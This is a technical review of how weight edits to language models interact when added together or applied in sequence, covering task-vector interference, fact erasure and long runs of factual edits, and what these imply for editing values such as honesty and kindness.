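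Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, both at 0, and the company tests kindness on two prompts. The kindness score is $u$ on the first prompt and $v$ on the second, and a reply counts as kind if its score reaches 1. The kindness edit is $(1, 1)$, which makes both replies kind. The honesty edit is $(1, -1)$. Its dot product with the kindness edit is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the edits are orthogonal.

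The honesty edit alone gives scores of 1 and −1, so only the first reply counts as kind. Adding the kindness edit raises the scores to 2 and 0, and still only the first reply counts as kind. The kindness edit therefore adds two kind replies when applied to the original model but none when applied after the honesty edit. The dot product does not reflect this difference because the honesty edit's effects on the two prompts cancel out.

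Two edits can also have a large dot product without interfering, if both make a large change to a third weight that affects neither set of prompts. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) therefore measures angles with a metric that depends on each task's data. Ordinary orthogonality is the special case in which the data weight every direction equally.

These examples are linear, and real networks are more complicated. *PermDoRA* (2026) reports on merging small add-on modules, each trained on one domain of questions, such as art or history. Slightly better angles between the modules did not produce better merged models. *PermDoRA* suggests that interference comes mostly from nonlinear features that the modules share, which angles between weights do not capture.

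Liu, Yin and colleagues offer a reason why orthogonality and low interference often occur together. They prove that if a model uses separate internal features for separate tasks, the linearised model is disentangled and its weight matrices have an orthogonal structure. Orthogonality and low interference would then both result from the separate features. The guarantee fails once two tasks share a feature, and honesty and kindness presumably share many, including whatever the model uses to recognise that a user wants approval.

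Their method, OrthoReg, tries to produce the symptom anyway. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty

$$\lambda\sum_l\left\lVert(\Delta W_l)^\top\Delta W_l-I\right\rVert_F^2$$

where $\Delta W_l$ is the change to layer $l$'s weight matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty is smallest when the columns of each change are at right angles to one another and have length 1. It needs no data from other tasks. Under the linear approximation, the researchers argue that it also limits the size of each task vector and pushes vectors for different tasks towards right angles. Measured similarities between the vectors did fall.

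On the largest CLIP model, OrthoReg raised the accuracy of an eight-task merge from 84.07% to 88.23%. The merged model's accuracy relative to the separately tuned models rose from 89% to 100%, which the researchers interpret as interference nearly vanishing. But these figures imply that the separate models got worse, falling from roughly 94% accuracy to roughly 88%. On the smallest model, the implied drop is from about 91% to about 78%, while merged accuracy rose by only 3 points. Some of the reduced interference therefore came from weaker edits. A company might accept that tradeoff, but it should compare the merged assistant with one given the best honesty edit it could have made, as well as with one given the weakened edit.

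Another approach penalises the side effects directly. The company could train for honesty while holding the model's outputs steady on the kindness data, but it may not have collected those data yet. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) replaces the other tasks' examples with a stored summary of curvature. Liu, Qian and colleagues use a general dataset in place of data from tasks that the developer has not seen. With ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their image models performed nearly as well as those trained by methods that had access to the other tasks' data. Using WikiText-103, a general text collection, also improved merged language models.

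They prove a bound on how well general data work as a stand-in for an unseen task. The general data protect the task to the extent that both are sensitive to the same directions in weight space. Edits can still interfere with the task along directions to which the general data are not sensitive. WikiText comes from Wikipedia, which contains few conversations in which someone hopes for praise, so holding outputs steady on it might protect grammar and general knowledge much better than kindness.

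### Mapping where task vectors interfere

Most of that evidence comes from image classifiers. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interference in language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned separate copies for tasks including mathematics, code, following instructions and safe responses, mostly with LoRA, using three seeds per task. They then added pairs of task vectors at strengths from 0 to 1.2.

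Their measure separates two effects that are easy to confuse. A safety vector might have less than twice the effect when the developer doubles its strength, which is a nonlinearity along one vector and has nothing to do with any other edit. To remove it, the researchers ran the original model, the model with only vector A at strength $\alpha$, the model with only vector B at strength $\beta$, and the model with both. They predicted the last from the first three:

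$$\ell_{\text{add}}=\ell_{\alpha,0}+\ell_{0,\beta}-\ell_{0,0}$$

where $\ell$ stands for the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. Suppose the score for the token "Sorry" is 1 in the original model, 3 with the safety vector and 0.5 with the code vector. The prediction for the merged model is then 2.5. Any curvature along the safety vector is already in the 3, so if the merged model's score is 1.5, the difference comes from the combination.

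The researchers calculated an interaction ratio by dividing the distance between the predicted and actual probabilities by the distance between the merged and original models. The ratio is zero when the two effects add exactly. The researchers also rescaled all the vectors to the same length so that a pair of edits would not look compatible merely because the edits were small.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ratio on code prompts was 6.0 percentage points higher for code plus safety than for code plus mathematics. The difference was 7.6 points on instruction prompts and 0.1 points on mathematics prompts, so whether two edits interfere depends on the prompt as well as the edits. The differences on code and instruction prompts persisted in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and in a small model with full fine-tuning, and they were larger at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion.

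The researchers then predicted that two tasks they had not yet trained, summarisation and translation, would interact strongly with safety and instruction following and weakly with mathematics. This gave four "high" pairs and two "low" pairs, and so eight high-versus-low comparisons. Averaged over six kinds of prompt, the high pair interacted more strongly in all eight. The comparisons share models, and the design allows only 12 ways of assigning the labels, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.083. But high pairs interacted more strongly than middle pairs in only five of eight comparisons, and on mathematics prompts alone, the high-versus-low predictions were right 37.5% of the time.

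Summaries of the weights, such as the angle between two vectors, failed to predict the interaction in new pairs. Functional similarity was more informative. Random vectors of the same length had ratios of at most 0.5%, while code plus mathematics averaged 2.5% and code plus safety averaged 8.5%. Two vectors trained on the same code task with different seeds had the highest ratio, 9.3%, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Adding those two vectors also doubles the movement in roughly one direction, so their ratio may partly reflect curvature. Still, if related edits interact more, values are a difficult case for adding edits together, because honesty and kindness probably have more in common than code and translation.

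### Interference that an evaluation can miss

The prompt's format had a surprisingly large effect. On 60 public coding prompts, Zhu and colleagues found a difference of 6.9 points between code plus safety and code plus mathematics. When they put the same prompts into the instruction template they had used in fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.3. They had predicted a similar fall with a standard chat template that the fine-tuning had never used, but the difference rose to 12.5. They also scored the programs that the merged models wrote, but the results were compatible with both no interaction and a moderate one.

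Developers usually evaluate an assistant in the same template they trained it with, so they could conclude that two edits don't interact when they still do on unformatted text. This may matter little if every user's message passes through the training template. It would matter more for a company that lets customers build products with their own formats.

A follow-up, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), found that the familiar template makes each task vector's own effect much larger. This increases the ratio's denominator, so a low ratio may not mean that the interaction itself is small. But with six merged tasks instead of two, the same template raised the ratio.

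Zhu also removed the interaction from the internal activations of merged models whose performance had collapsed, and none of the lost performance came back. The damage came from the individual task vectors, and in those cases the merging method that best preserved behaviour had the highest measured interference. The two-prompt example shows how a merge can fail without interaction. Its scores add exactly, but the merged model still fails to be kind on the second prompt. A low interaction ratio therefore can't replace testing the merged assistant directly for honesty and kindness, preferably in more than one format.

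### What changes when edits start from the current model

Adding edits together avoids order effects only if every edit is computed from the same original model. A company that trains each release from the previous one doesn't meet this condition. It could keep the original model and compute every edit from it, but by the time it added the later edits, the model receiving them would differ from the original.

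The clearest comparison between these two ways of working involves erasing facts. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, developed a formula for finding the part of a weight matrix that supports a given concept, which they call its engram. For a weight matrix $W$, the engram is

$$W^+=W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-)^{\dagger}$$

where $\Sigma^+$ summarises the layer's inputs on text about the concept, $\Sigma^-$ does the same for other text, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. If some input direction carries nine units of activity in text about the concept and one unit elsewhere, the formula assigns 90% of the weight in that direction to the concept. To erase the concept, the developer subtracts $\alpha W^+$.

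Kwon and colleagues tested this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had memorised facts about fictitious authors. At a uniform strength of 0.6, exact recall of the targeted facts nearly disappeared, while a score for the model's remaining usefulness fell from 1 to 0.88. Since the method computes each engram once, a developer can subtract any combination of them without further training. In an appendix, Kwon and colleagues hypothesise more broadly that learned concepts lie on a commutative manifold, where combining A and B "reaches a consistent equilibrium regardless of the learning sequence". They left the behaviour of engrams over time to future work.

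The formula itself gives reason to doubt that this holds for edits made in sequence. Write the engram of A as $WP_A$ and that of B as $WP_B$, and suppose for simplicity that the layer's inputs stay the same. Subtracting both from the original gives $W(I-\alpha P_A-\alpha P_B)$. If the developer erases A and then recomputes B's engram from the edited weights, the result is

$$W(I-\alpha P_A)(I-\alpha P_B)=W(I-\alpha P_A-\alpha P_B+\alpha^2P_AP_B)$$

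The extra term $\alpha^2P_AP_B$ vanishes if the concepts use entirely separate input directions. Otherwise, adding the edits and applying them in sequence give different results. The two orders also give different results whenever $P_AP_B$ differs from $P_BP_A$, and this difference also grows with $\alpha^2$. At a strength of 0.6, $\alpha^2$ is 0.36, so the correction is not small. In a deep network, each edit to an early layer also changes the inputs to later layers.

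Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, tested the hypothesis on three chat and language models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters, using Kwon and colleagues' software and their strength of 0.6. Schessl chose six facts that overlapped to different degrees. Two were that the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are in Paris, two located the Colosseum in Rome and a landmark in Berlin, and the others linked insulin with the pancreas and the Python language with its creator. Schessl erased the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and insulin in that order, using engrams computed from the original model in one copy of each model and recomputing the next engram after every erasure in the other.

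The final weights of the two copies differed by 61–71% of the size of the whole edit. This doesn't prove that order matters, because recomputing can change the result even when order doesn't. For example, if two concepts each account for half of a single weight, subtracting both at a strength of 0.6 leaves 40% of it, while recomputing after the first subtraction leaves $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ in either order. To test the effect of order, Schessl also erased two pairs of facts in both orders, recomputing each time. The table gives every difference as a share of the size of the edit.

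| Model | Added versus recomputed | Two orders, Eiffel Tower and Louvre | Two orders, Eiffel Tower and Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71% | 100% | 58% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 64% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 61% | 81% | 68% |

In all three models, order mattered more for the two Paris landmarks than for the unrelated pair, as expected from the overlap term. But it still had a considerable effect on the unrelated pair, and in the smallest model the effects for the two kinds of pair were fairly similar.

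Some of these differences in weights changed the model's behaviour. Schessl measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer on a held-out sentence for each fact. In Qwen3, the result for the Colosseum, which neither edit targeted, depended on the order in which Schessl erased the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The model gave each token of the correct answer a probability of about 43% in one order and about 0.15% in the other. In every model, the layer-input statistics for facts that Schessl never erased also moved further from the original with each erasure. Schessl did not test whether general abilities such as arithmetic declined with this internal change.

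### The return of erased facts

Later edits sometimes brought back part of what an earlier one had removed. In Qwen2, the original model gave the Eiffel Tower answer a probability of about 95% per token. Erasing the fact cut this to about 0.01%. Schessl then erased a fact about the Colosseum and one about insulin, and the probability rose to about 0.5% after the first edit and about 0.8% after the second.

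That is a large relative increase, but a model at 0.8% would still rarely give the answer. Qwen3's answer also became more likely after the last erasure, but at least part of that rise only reversed a drop after the previous one. In TinyLlama, the answer was unlikely to begin with, and its probability changed little. Still, anyone who must prove that a model has lost some information may need to test it again after the next edit. The same would apply to a company that removed a dangerous disposition in one release and then trained the next to be kind.

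Schessl's work is a short, single-author note covering six facts, one main sequence and one edit strength. The calculations are deterministic, and Schessl did not use multiple seeds or alternative sets of sentences to show how much the results vary. Erasing a fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower stands, is also very different from making an assistant more honest.

The edits were also unusually large. In Qwen2, the three erasures together changed the edited weights by 81% of their original size, compared with about a third in the other two models. The damage in Qwen2 spread to unrelated facts, including the insulin fact before it was erased. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had found that task vectors add well only near the original weights, and these models were far from theirs. In the simplified formula, the gap between adding and recomputing shrinks with $\alpha^2$ while the edit shrinks with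 $\alpha$, so an edit at a tenth of the strength should have about a tenth of the relative gap. Schessl did not test weaker edits, where adding should be most accurate.

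## What thousands of factual edits do to a model

Schessl's main series stopped after three erasures. Other researchers have made 10,000 or more factual edits to one model, so factual editing provides the longest record of what repeated changes do. In most of these runs the model eventually collapsed, meaning that it stopped accepting new facts, lost the ones it had learned and failed simple tests of language understanding. Much of this damage comes from how the methods combine each edit with earlier ones, and newer methods avoid most of it.

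### How a method writes a fact into a matrix

In each layer of a language model, one weight matrix computes the key vector. A second matrix, $W$, turns the key vector into the output vector, which the layer adds to the model's running computation. Locate-then-edit methods change $W$, usually in a few early layers.

Suppose a developer wants the model to complete "The president of the United States is" with a new name. The method runs the prompt through the model and records the key vector $k$ at the last token of the subject, "States". ROME averages this key over several copies of the prompt with random text in front, so that the edit also works in other contexts. The method then uses gradient descent to search for an output vector $v$ that makes the new name the most likely continuation. The residual, $r = v - Wk$, is the gap between this target and the current output.

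The method now has to change $W$ so that $k$ produces $v$, or something close to it, while other keys go on producing their old outputs. A large sample of keys, collected in a matrix $K_0$, stands for everything the model should keep. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, took 100,000 of them from random Wikipedia facts. MEMIT, a method from 2023, finds the change $\Delta$ to the original matrix $W_0$ that minimises

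$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert (W_0+\Delta)k_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta K_0\rVert^2$$

The sum measures how far each of the $t$ edits is from its target, and the last term measures how much the change disturbs the old outputs. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer:

$$\Delta=\Big(\sum_i r_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_ik_i^\top+\lambda K_0K_0^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

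The left-hand factor adds the missing output along each key. The inverse matrix weakens the change in directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

ROME makes one edit at a time and requires the new output to match the target exactly. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, allows changes only in the null space of $K_0$, meaning the directions that the sampled keys do not use. If that restriction held exactly, no edit could alter the outputs for those keys.

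Batch editing puts all the edits into these sums and solves once, while a simple sequential method solves for one edit at a time.

### The first long runs

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the smaller GPT2-XL one fact at a time. They used CounterFact, a collection of about 22,000 false statements, such as a wrong twin city for Porto. With the editing method ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and made more and more mistakes about related facts. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model unusable. Another method, MEMIT, lasted for about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and caused it to forget roughly a third as many facts as ROME did.

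The researchers called the edits that wrecked a model "disabling edits". With ROME, a disabling edit also broke a fresh model when applied to it first, and it moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. Its place in the series therefore determined only when the model collapsed. With MEMIT, an edit that broke a heavily edited model left a fresh one working, so the earlier edits must have contributed.

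A programming error caused ROME's sudden collapses. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that the code used the averaged key in some parts of the update formula and the plain key in others. The formula divides by $k^\top C^{-1}k$, where $C = K_0K_0^\top$. The divisor is always positive when both copies of $k$ are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, which makes the update enormous.

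Using one kind of key throughout removed the sudden collapses. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, the corrected code made the new answer more probable than the old one in 97.9% of cases, compared with 62.4% for the original code. Even a ruined model can score around 50% on this measure by chance. The model still declined gradually. It got related facts right 80.6% of the time when every edit started from a fresh model, but only 59.5% after 5,000 edits in sequence.

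### Why the weights keep growing

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to each of four models, one fact per update. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits. Batch editing, which solves for all the facts together, still worked with 10,000, so the number of facts the matrix had to hold can't explain the collapse.

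The researchers divided sequential methods by how they treat earlier edits. A history-agnostic method, such as the original MEMIT, ignores them. A history-aware method, such as AlphaEdit, adds the keys of earlier edits to the keys it protects. Liu and colleagues also derived a sequential method that always gives the same matrix as batch editing. They then proved upper limits on the size of the edited matrix after $t$ edits, measured by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

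$$\begin{aligned}\text{history-agnostic:}\quad&\lVert W_t\rVert\le\lVert W_0\rVert+\frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t\\ \text{history-aware:}\quad&\lVert W_t\rVert\le\lVert W_0\rVert+\frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\log t)\\ \text{batch-equivalent:}\quad&\lVert W_t\rVert\le\lVert W_0\rVert+\frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}\end{aligned}$$

Here $C_r$ and $C_k$ are the maximum lengths of the residuals and keys, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$, and $\alpha$ describes how well the keys cover every direction. The possible drift grows linearly with the number of edits, grows logarithmically, or does not grow.

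A matrix with one entry shows where the difference comes from. The entry $w$ starts at 0, every edit has the key 1 and the target 1, and the penalty for changing old outputs has strength 1. Batch editing with $t$ edits minimises $t(w-1)^2+w^2$, which gives $w=t/(t+1)$ and never passes the target. A history-agnostic method adds 1/2 every time, because it solves the same one-edit problem. A history-aware method adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, because each earlier key increases the penalty. However, it doesn't subtract the distance that earlier edits have covered.

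| Method | After 10 edits | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | 5 | 500 | 5,000 |
| History-aware | 2.0 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Batch-equivalent | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

In practice, edits rarely have identical keys, and editing methods usually recompute each target from the current model. But thousands of edits with partly overlapping keys can still push the weights in similar directions.

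Measured growth follows this pattern fairly well. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked one GPT-J matrix under history-agnostic MEMIT. Its norm rose from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits and to 20,947 after 10,000. In Liu and colleagues' runs, history-aware MEMIT lasted much longer, but around 6,000 edits the norm rose steeply and test scores fell sharply. This growth is faster than logarithmic, but it doesn't contradict the proof, because the limits assume that keys and residuals stay below a fixed length. Both can grow with the weights once a model starts to fail.

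Protecting earlier keys should preserve general ability as well as earlier edits, because it reduces the total change to the weights. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) proves this reduction for the case where the updates do not point against one another. Each protected key weakens later changes in its own direction, so overlapping edits add up less.

They also tried three cruder ways of reducing the drift on Llama 3: doubling the penalty $\lambda$, protecting the keys of randomly chosen facts instead of the edited ones, and deleting the smallest entries of each update. All three reduced the drift somewhat but made the edits less successful, so the benefit comes from protecting the directions that earlier edits actually used.

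### What the growth damages

Some changes to a matrix do far more harm than others of the same size. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate channels:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i\,p_i^\top$$

Each channel takes the part of the input that lies along $p_i$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Llama 3's matrices from only their strongest channels. With channels that made up 5% of the total strength, the model kept about 63% of its performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The researchers then added random changes of equal size to different groups of channels. Changes to the strongest channels sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest had little or no effect.

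To see what editing does to these channels, they used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and GLUE scores held steady at first, declined rapidly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Over the same period, the dominant directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their original positions.

The timing alone doesn't prove that this rotation caused the collapse. An overall measure of the dominant channels stayed close to its original value for many rounds and dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. Blocking changes to these channels largely prevents the collapse, which is better evidence. But blocking these changes also keeps the matrix from growing, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of their direction from the effect of their size.

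Later edits may also keep changing the same weights. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied MEND, which uses a trained network to turn an example into a weight change, to a model that answers questions about images. The early edits changed different sets of weights, but later ones repeatedly changed a small shared set, which the researchers called an "edit core". Most of the updates also pointed in similar directions, so they accumulated instead of cancelling out. This result is weak evidence about MEMIT or AlphaEdit because the series had only ten edits and MEND, unlike them, is not a locate-then-edit method. It does match the *BetaEdit* proof's condition that updates do not oppose one another.

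Another problem with AlphaEdit is that the null space it relies on barely exists. In practice, the sampled keys use every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats very weak directions as unused. Each edit therefore slightly changes the outputs that the method is supposed to protect, which Liu, Liu and Li call knowledge leakage. They measured it as the size of $(W_0+\Delta)K_0-W_0K_0$, which would be zero if the protection were perfect. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the leakage kept growing and was often greater than MEMIT's, even though MEMIT does not guarantee perfect protection.

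### An update that matches batch editing

Liu, Liu and colleagues' sequential method keeps a running summary of the protected keys, starting from $A_0=\lambda K_0K_0^\top$. With equal weight on every edit, the update is

$$A_t=A_{t-1}+k_tk_t^\top,\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}+(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top A_t^{-1}$$

The part in parentheses is the gap between the target output and the current matrix's output. If earlier edits have moved the output most of the way to the target, the gap is small and so is the update. In the one-entry example, the first edit moves the weight to 1/2. The second edit divides the remaining gap of 1/2 by 3 and adds the result to the weight, giving 2/3, the same value that batch editing gives for two edits.

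This method stores the matrix $A_t$ instead of the old examples that replay needs, and the matrix stays the same size however many edits the developer makes. For Llama 3 it takes up about 0.8 gigabytes per edited layer. Because the loss is a squared error, $A_t$ and the current weights contain everything about past edits that the solution depends on. The DPO loss isn't a squared error in the weights, so preference training has no exact equivalent.

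The table shows how the method performed with MEMIT's objective on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Success means the new answer is the model's top choice. MMLU is an exam covering many subjects.

| CounterFact edits | Success | Success on paraphrased prompts | MMLU | Sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 72.5% | 84.0% |
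| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 70.5% | 81.5% |

The norm of the weights in the earliest edited layer kept rising, from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000. The growth slowed from 7 over the second thousand edits to 3 over the last thousand, which fits growth towards a limit. In the next layer, the norm rose from 177 to 189 over the same edits.

Most of the other methods that Liu and colleagues tested did much worse. After 6,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, their method had a success rate of 96.4%, compared with 64.6% for the next best. When they instead trained a new LoRA module for each fact and merged it into the model before the next edit, the model scored zero after 300 edits. Liu, Liu and Li report 48% after 300 edits for the same kind of training, but zero by 5,000. Training on one sentence at a time is a harsh way to use LoRA, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform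 when trained on thousands of varied examples.

### When the order of edits stops mattering

Written out in full, the matrix after $t$ edits is

$$W_t=W_0+\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}k_ik_i^\top+\lambda K_0K_0^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

with every residual measured on the original model. Each edit appears only as a term in two sums, and a sum is the same in any order. If the key and output vectors are fixed in advance, every ordering of the 10,000 edits therefore ends at the same matrix.

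The result of a history-aware method depends on the order of the edits. Suppose two edits in the one-entry example share the key 1 but have the targets 1 and 3, with residuals measured on the original model. A history-aware method gives $1/2+3/3=1.5$ if the edit with target 1 comes first and $3/2+1/3\approx1.83$ if it comes second, because the penalty is smaller for the first edit. The batch-equivalent method gives $4/3$ either way. A history-agnostic method with fixed vectors also gives the same answer in both orders, $1/2+3/2=2$, but its weights can grow without limit and wreck the model.

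Sometimes a developer wants the order of edits to matter. If one edit names a president and a later edit names the successor, both have nearly the same key. The formula gives them equal weight, so the result is a compromise between the two names. To replace the old fact, the developer would have to subtract its terms from both sums before adding the new fact's terms.

The guarantee depends on conditions that are often not met. As with task vectors, the developer has to compute every edit from the original model, which here means taking every key and target from that model.

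Editing several layers can break this condition, because a change to layer 4 alters the input to layer 5, and so the keys there. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues avoided this by treating the layers as separate problems. They also made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with the usual version of MEMIT, in which the layers depend on one another. Keeping the original targets gave a success rate of 89.7% on CounterFact, compared with 92.1% for batch editing. Recomputing the targets from the current model raised it to 93.8%. On ZsRE, a collection of factual questions, recomputing gave 98.3%, compared with 91.3% for batch editing. But recomputing also made the results depend on the order of the edits, because each target now depended on the earlier edits.

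Rounding errors also build up. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing the same formula:

| Computation, 10,000 CounterFact edits | Success |
|---|---|
| Update both the inverse and the weights from their previous values | 81.2% |
| Recompute the inverse, but update the weights from their previous values | 88.2% |
| Compute the weights from the original matrix and the two sums | 91.3% |
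| Batch editing | 91.3% |

The results in the first two rows would match those of batch editing if the computer stored numbers exactly. Rounding alone can therefore cause a loss of ten percentage points over a long run of edits. It can also make the result depend slightly on the order of the edits, because rounding errors accumulate from one edit to the next.

A method can protect earlier edits and still treat early and late ones differently. Sun and colleagues edited facts in six languages, 400 per language, in steps of 100. Their method, LangEdit, restricts each update to directions that earlier updates left nearly unused. Compared with earlier methods, it improved editing accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points and performance on general multilingual tasks by up to 5.65 points. A language edited late has fewer free directions than one edited early, so order can affect the result. But 2,400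 edits can add at most 2,400 protected directions, and each edited matrix in Llama 3 has 14,336 input directions, so order should matter much less here than after many more edits.

### Other ways to prevent collapse

Zhang and colleagues designed REVIVE to protect the dominant channels directly. It takes the update from any editing method, expresses it in terms of the original matrix's channels and deletes every part that reads from a dominant input direction or writes to a dominant output direction, so that only the weaker channels change. The norm of the GPT-J matrix had reached 20,947 under MEMIT, but rose only to 163 with REVIVE added. Llama 3 models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their GLUE performance after 10,000 edits, whereas with MEMIT alone performance had fallen almost to zero after 3,000.

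BetaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's restriction but puts back the penalty for disturbing old outputs, because the null space is only approximate. It also recalculates the protected directions every 1,000 edits to include the facts added so far. On Llama 3, if either change was left out, the success rate on CounterFact was zero after 5,000 edits. With both, it was 89.0% after 5,000 edits and 73.2% after 10,000.

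Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, edit weights by multiplication instead of addition. Their method, MOSE, computes a matrix $R$ that rotates or reflects outputs without stretching them, and changes $W$ to $RW$. They prove that this leaves the norm unchanged. It also preserves the condition number, the ratio of the largest channel strength to the smallest nonzero one, which indicates how strongly the matrix can magnify small errors. The edited models kept about 96% of their general ability.

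Keeping the norm constant is not enough to protect a model. Multiplying every entry of $W$ by −1 preserves both the norm and the condition number but flips the sign of every output. MOSE works only because it also chooses the rotation that best preserves old outputs while fitting the new ones. MOSE may also bring back order effects, because the result of two rotations in more than two dimensions usually depends on their order.

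The table compares success rates on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. REVIVE's figures are for ZsRE and the others are for CounterFact.

| Remedy | Edits | Separate updates | Comparison method | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVIVE added to MEMIT | 10,000 | 100 | MEMIT, 0.1% | 83.5% |
| REVIVE added to AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 100 | AlphaEdit, 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BetaEdit | 10,000 | 10,000 | AlphaEdit, 0% | 73.2% |
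| MOSE | 4,000 | 4,000 | AlphaEdit, 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 10,000 | AlphaEdit, failed after about 2,000 | 92.5% |

These figures can't be used to rank the remedies, because AlphaEdit's results varied so much between experiments. On CounterFact, it failed after about 2,000 edits in Liu, Liu and colleagues' test, but still had a success rate of 90.2% after 4,000 in Xu and colleagues' test. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the edited model's general abilities collapsed only after 8,000 edits. The results also depend on which model is edited. On GPT-J, Liu, Liu and Li found that AlphaEdit still had a success rate of 82.6% after 10,000 edits, close to BetaEdit's 86.0%.

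One likely reason for the differences is the number of times the weights were updated. Zhang and colleagues made edits in groups of 100, solving for each group together, so their longest run of 20,000 edits changed the weights only 200 times. Liu, Liu and colleagues changed the weights 10,000 times. They also added four other filters of the same general kind as REVIVE to a version of AlphaEdit that ignored earlier edits, and these postponed the collapse by only a few hundred edits. Whether REVIVE would prevent collapse over 10,000 separate updates is unknown. The number of edits therefore means little without the number of updates, and the same would be true for value edits.

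### Losses that a better update rule does not remove

Comparing sequential editing with batch editing separates two causes of damage. If a sequential method collapses where batch editing succeeds on the same facts, the sequential method's update rule is the cause. If batch editing also gets worse as the number of facts grows, the damage comes from fitting so many edits into the same matrices.

By this test, most of the severe failures came from the update rule or, in ROME's case, from a coding mistake. But batch editing's success rate on Qwen3-8B also fell, from 97.6% with 2,000 CounterFact edits to 91.3% with 10,000. The best version of the sequential method had the same scores, so making the edits one after another did not add to the decline.

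Side effects on other facts depend much more on the method. Before editing, Llama 3's top choice was the correct answer on 21.8% of CounterFact's prompts about unrelated facts. After 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, this had fallen by more than half, to 10.2%. General exams can miss such serious losses. The model's MMLU score fell only from 59.0 to 57.4 between 5,000 and 10,000 edits. A better update rule can avoid most of the loss. In a similar test by Liu, Liu and colleagues, a model edited with the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit still gave the right answer on 20.8% of the unrelated prompts.

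Edits that share a key are harder to fix, because one matrix cannot turn the same key into two different outputs. CounterFact avoids this problem because each edit is about a different subject. Liu, Liu and Li recreated it by taking the key from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of from the subject. On Llama 3, history-aware editing had a success rate of 54.7% after 300 edits with last-token keys, compared with 96.8% with subject keys. After 2,000 edits, the rates were 0% and 95.6%, respectively. Long runs of factual edits therefore succeed partly because each fact has its own subject, but an edit meant to make a model more honest may not have one.

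## How far moral and personality edits resemble factual ones

The lack of a subject is one reason to doubt that long runs of factual edits reveal much about values. The argument that they do works by analogy:

1. Long series of factual edits damage earlier edits and general ability.
2. Value edits change the same weights.
3. So long series of value edits will cause the same damage.

Both premises need qualifying. Values also differ from facts in ways that make editing them safer in some respects, and riskier in others, than the analogy with factual edits suggests.

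### What the analogy can support

Factual editing causes its worst damage only with certain update formulas. DPO uses none of these formulas, so training an assistant with it won't necessarily cause the same damage.

DPO resembles the history-agnostic methods in one way, since those methods solve the same problem at every edit however far earlier edits have moved the weights. At the start of a new DPO round, the model and its reference are identical, so both log ratios in the loss are zero. The loss on every comparison is then $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$, or about 0.69, even if the model is already very kind. A second round of kindness training gives each comparison the same initial weight as the first, and again rewards the model for widening the gap between kind and unkind replies. If the company kept the original model as the reference, an already kind model would start with a lower loss and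 the training would push it less. This is a reason to suspect that repeated, similar edits could add up, but it is not evidence that they do.

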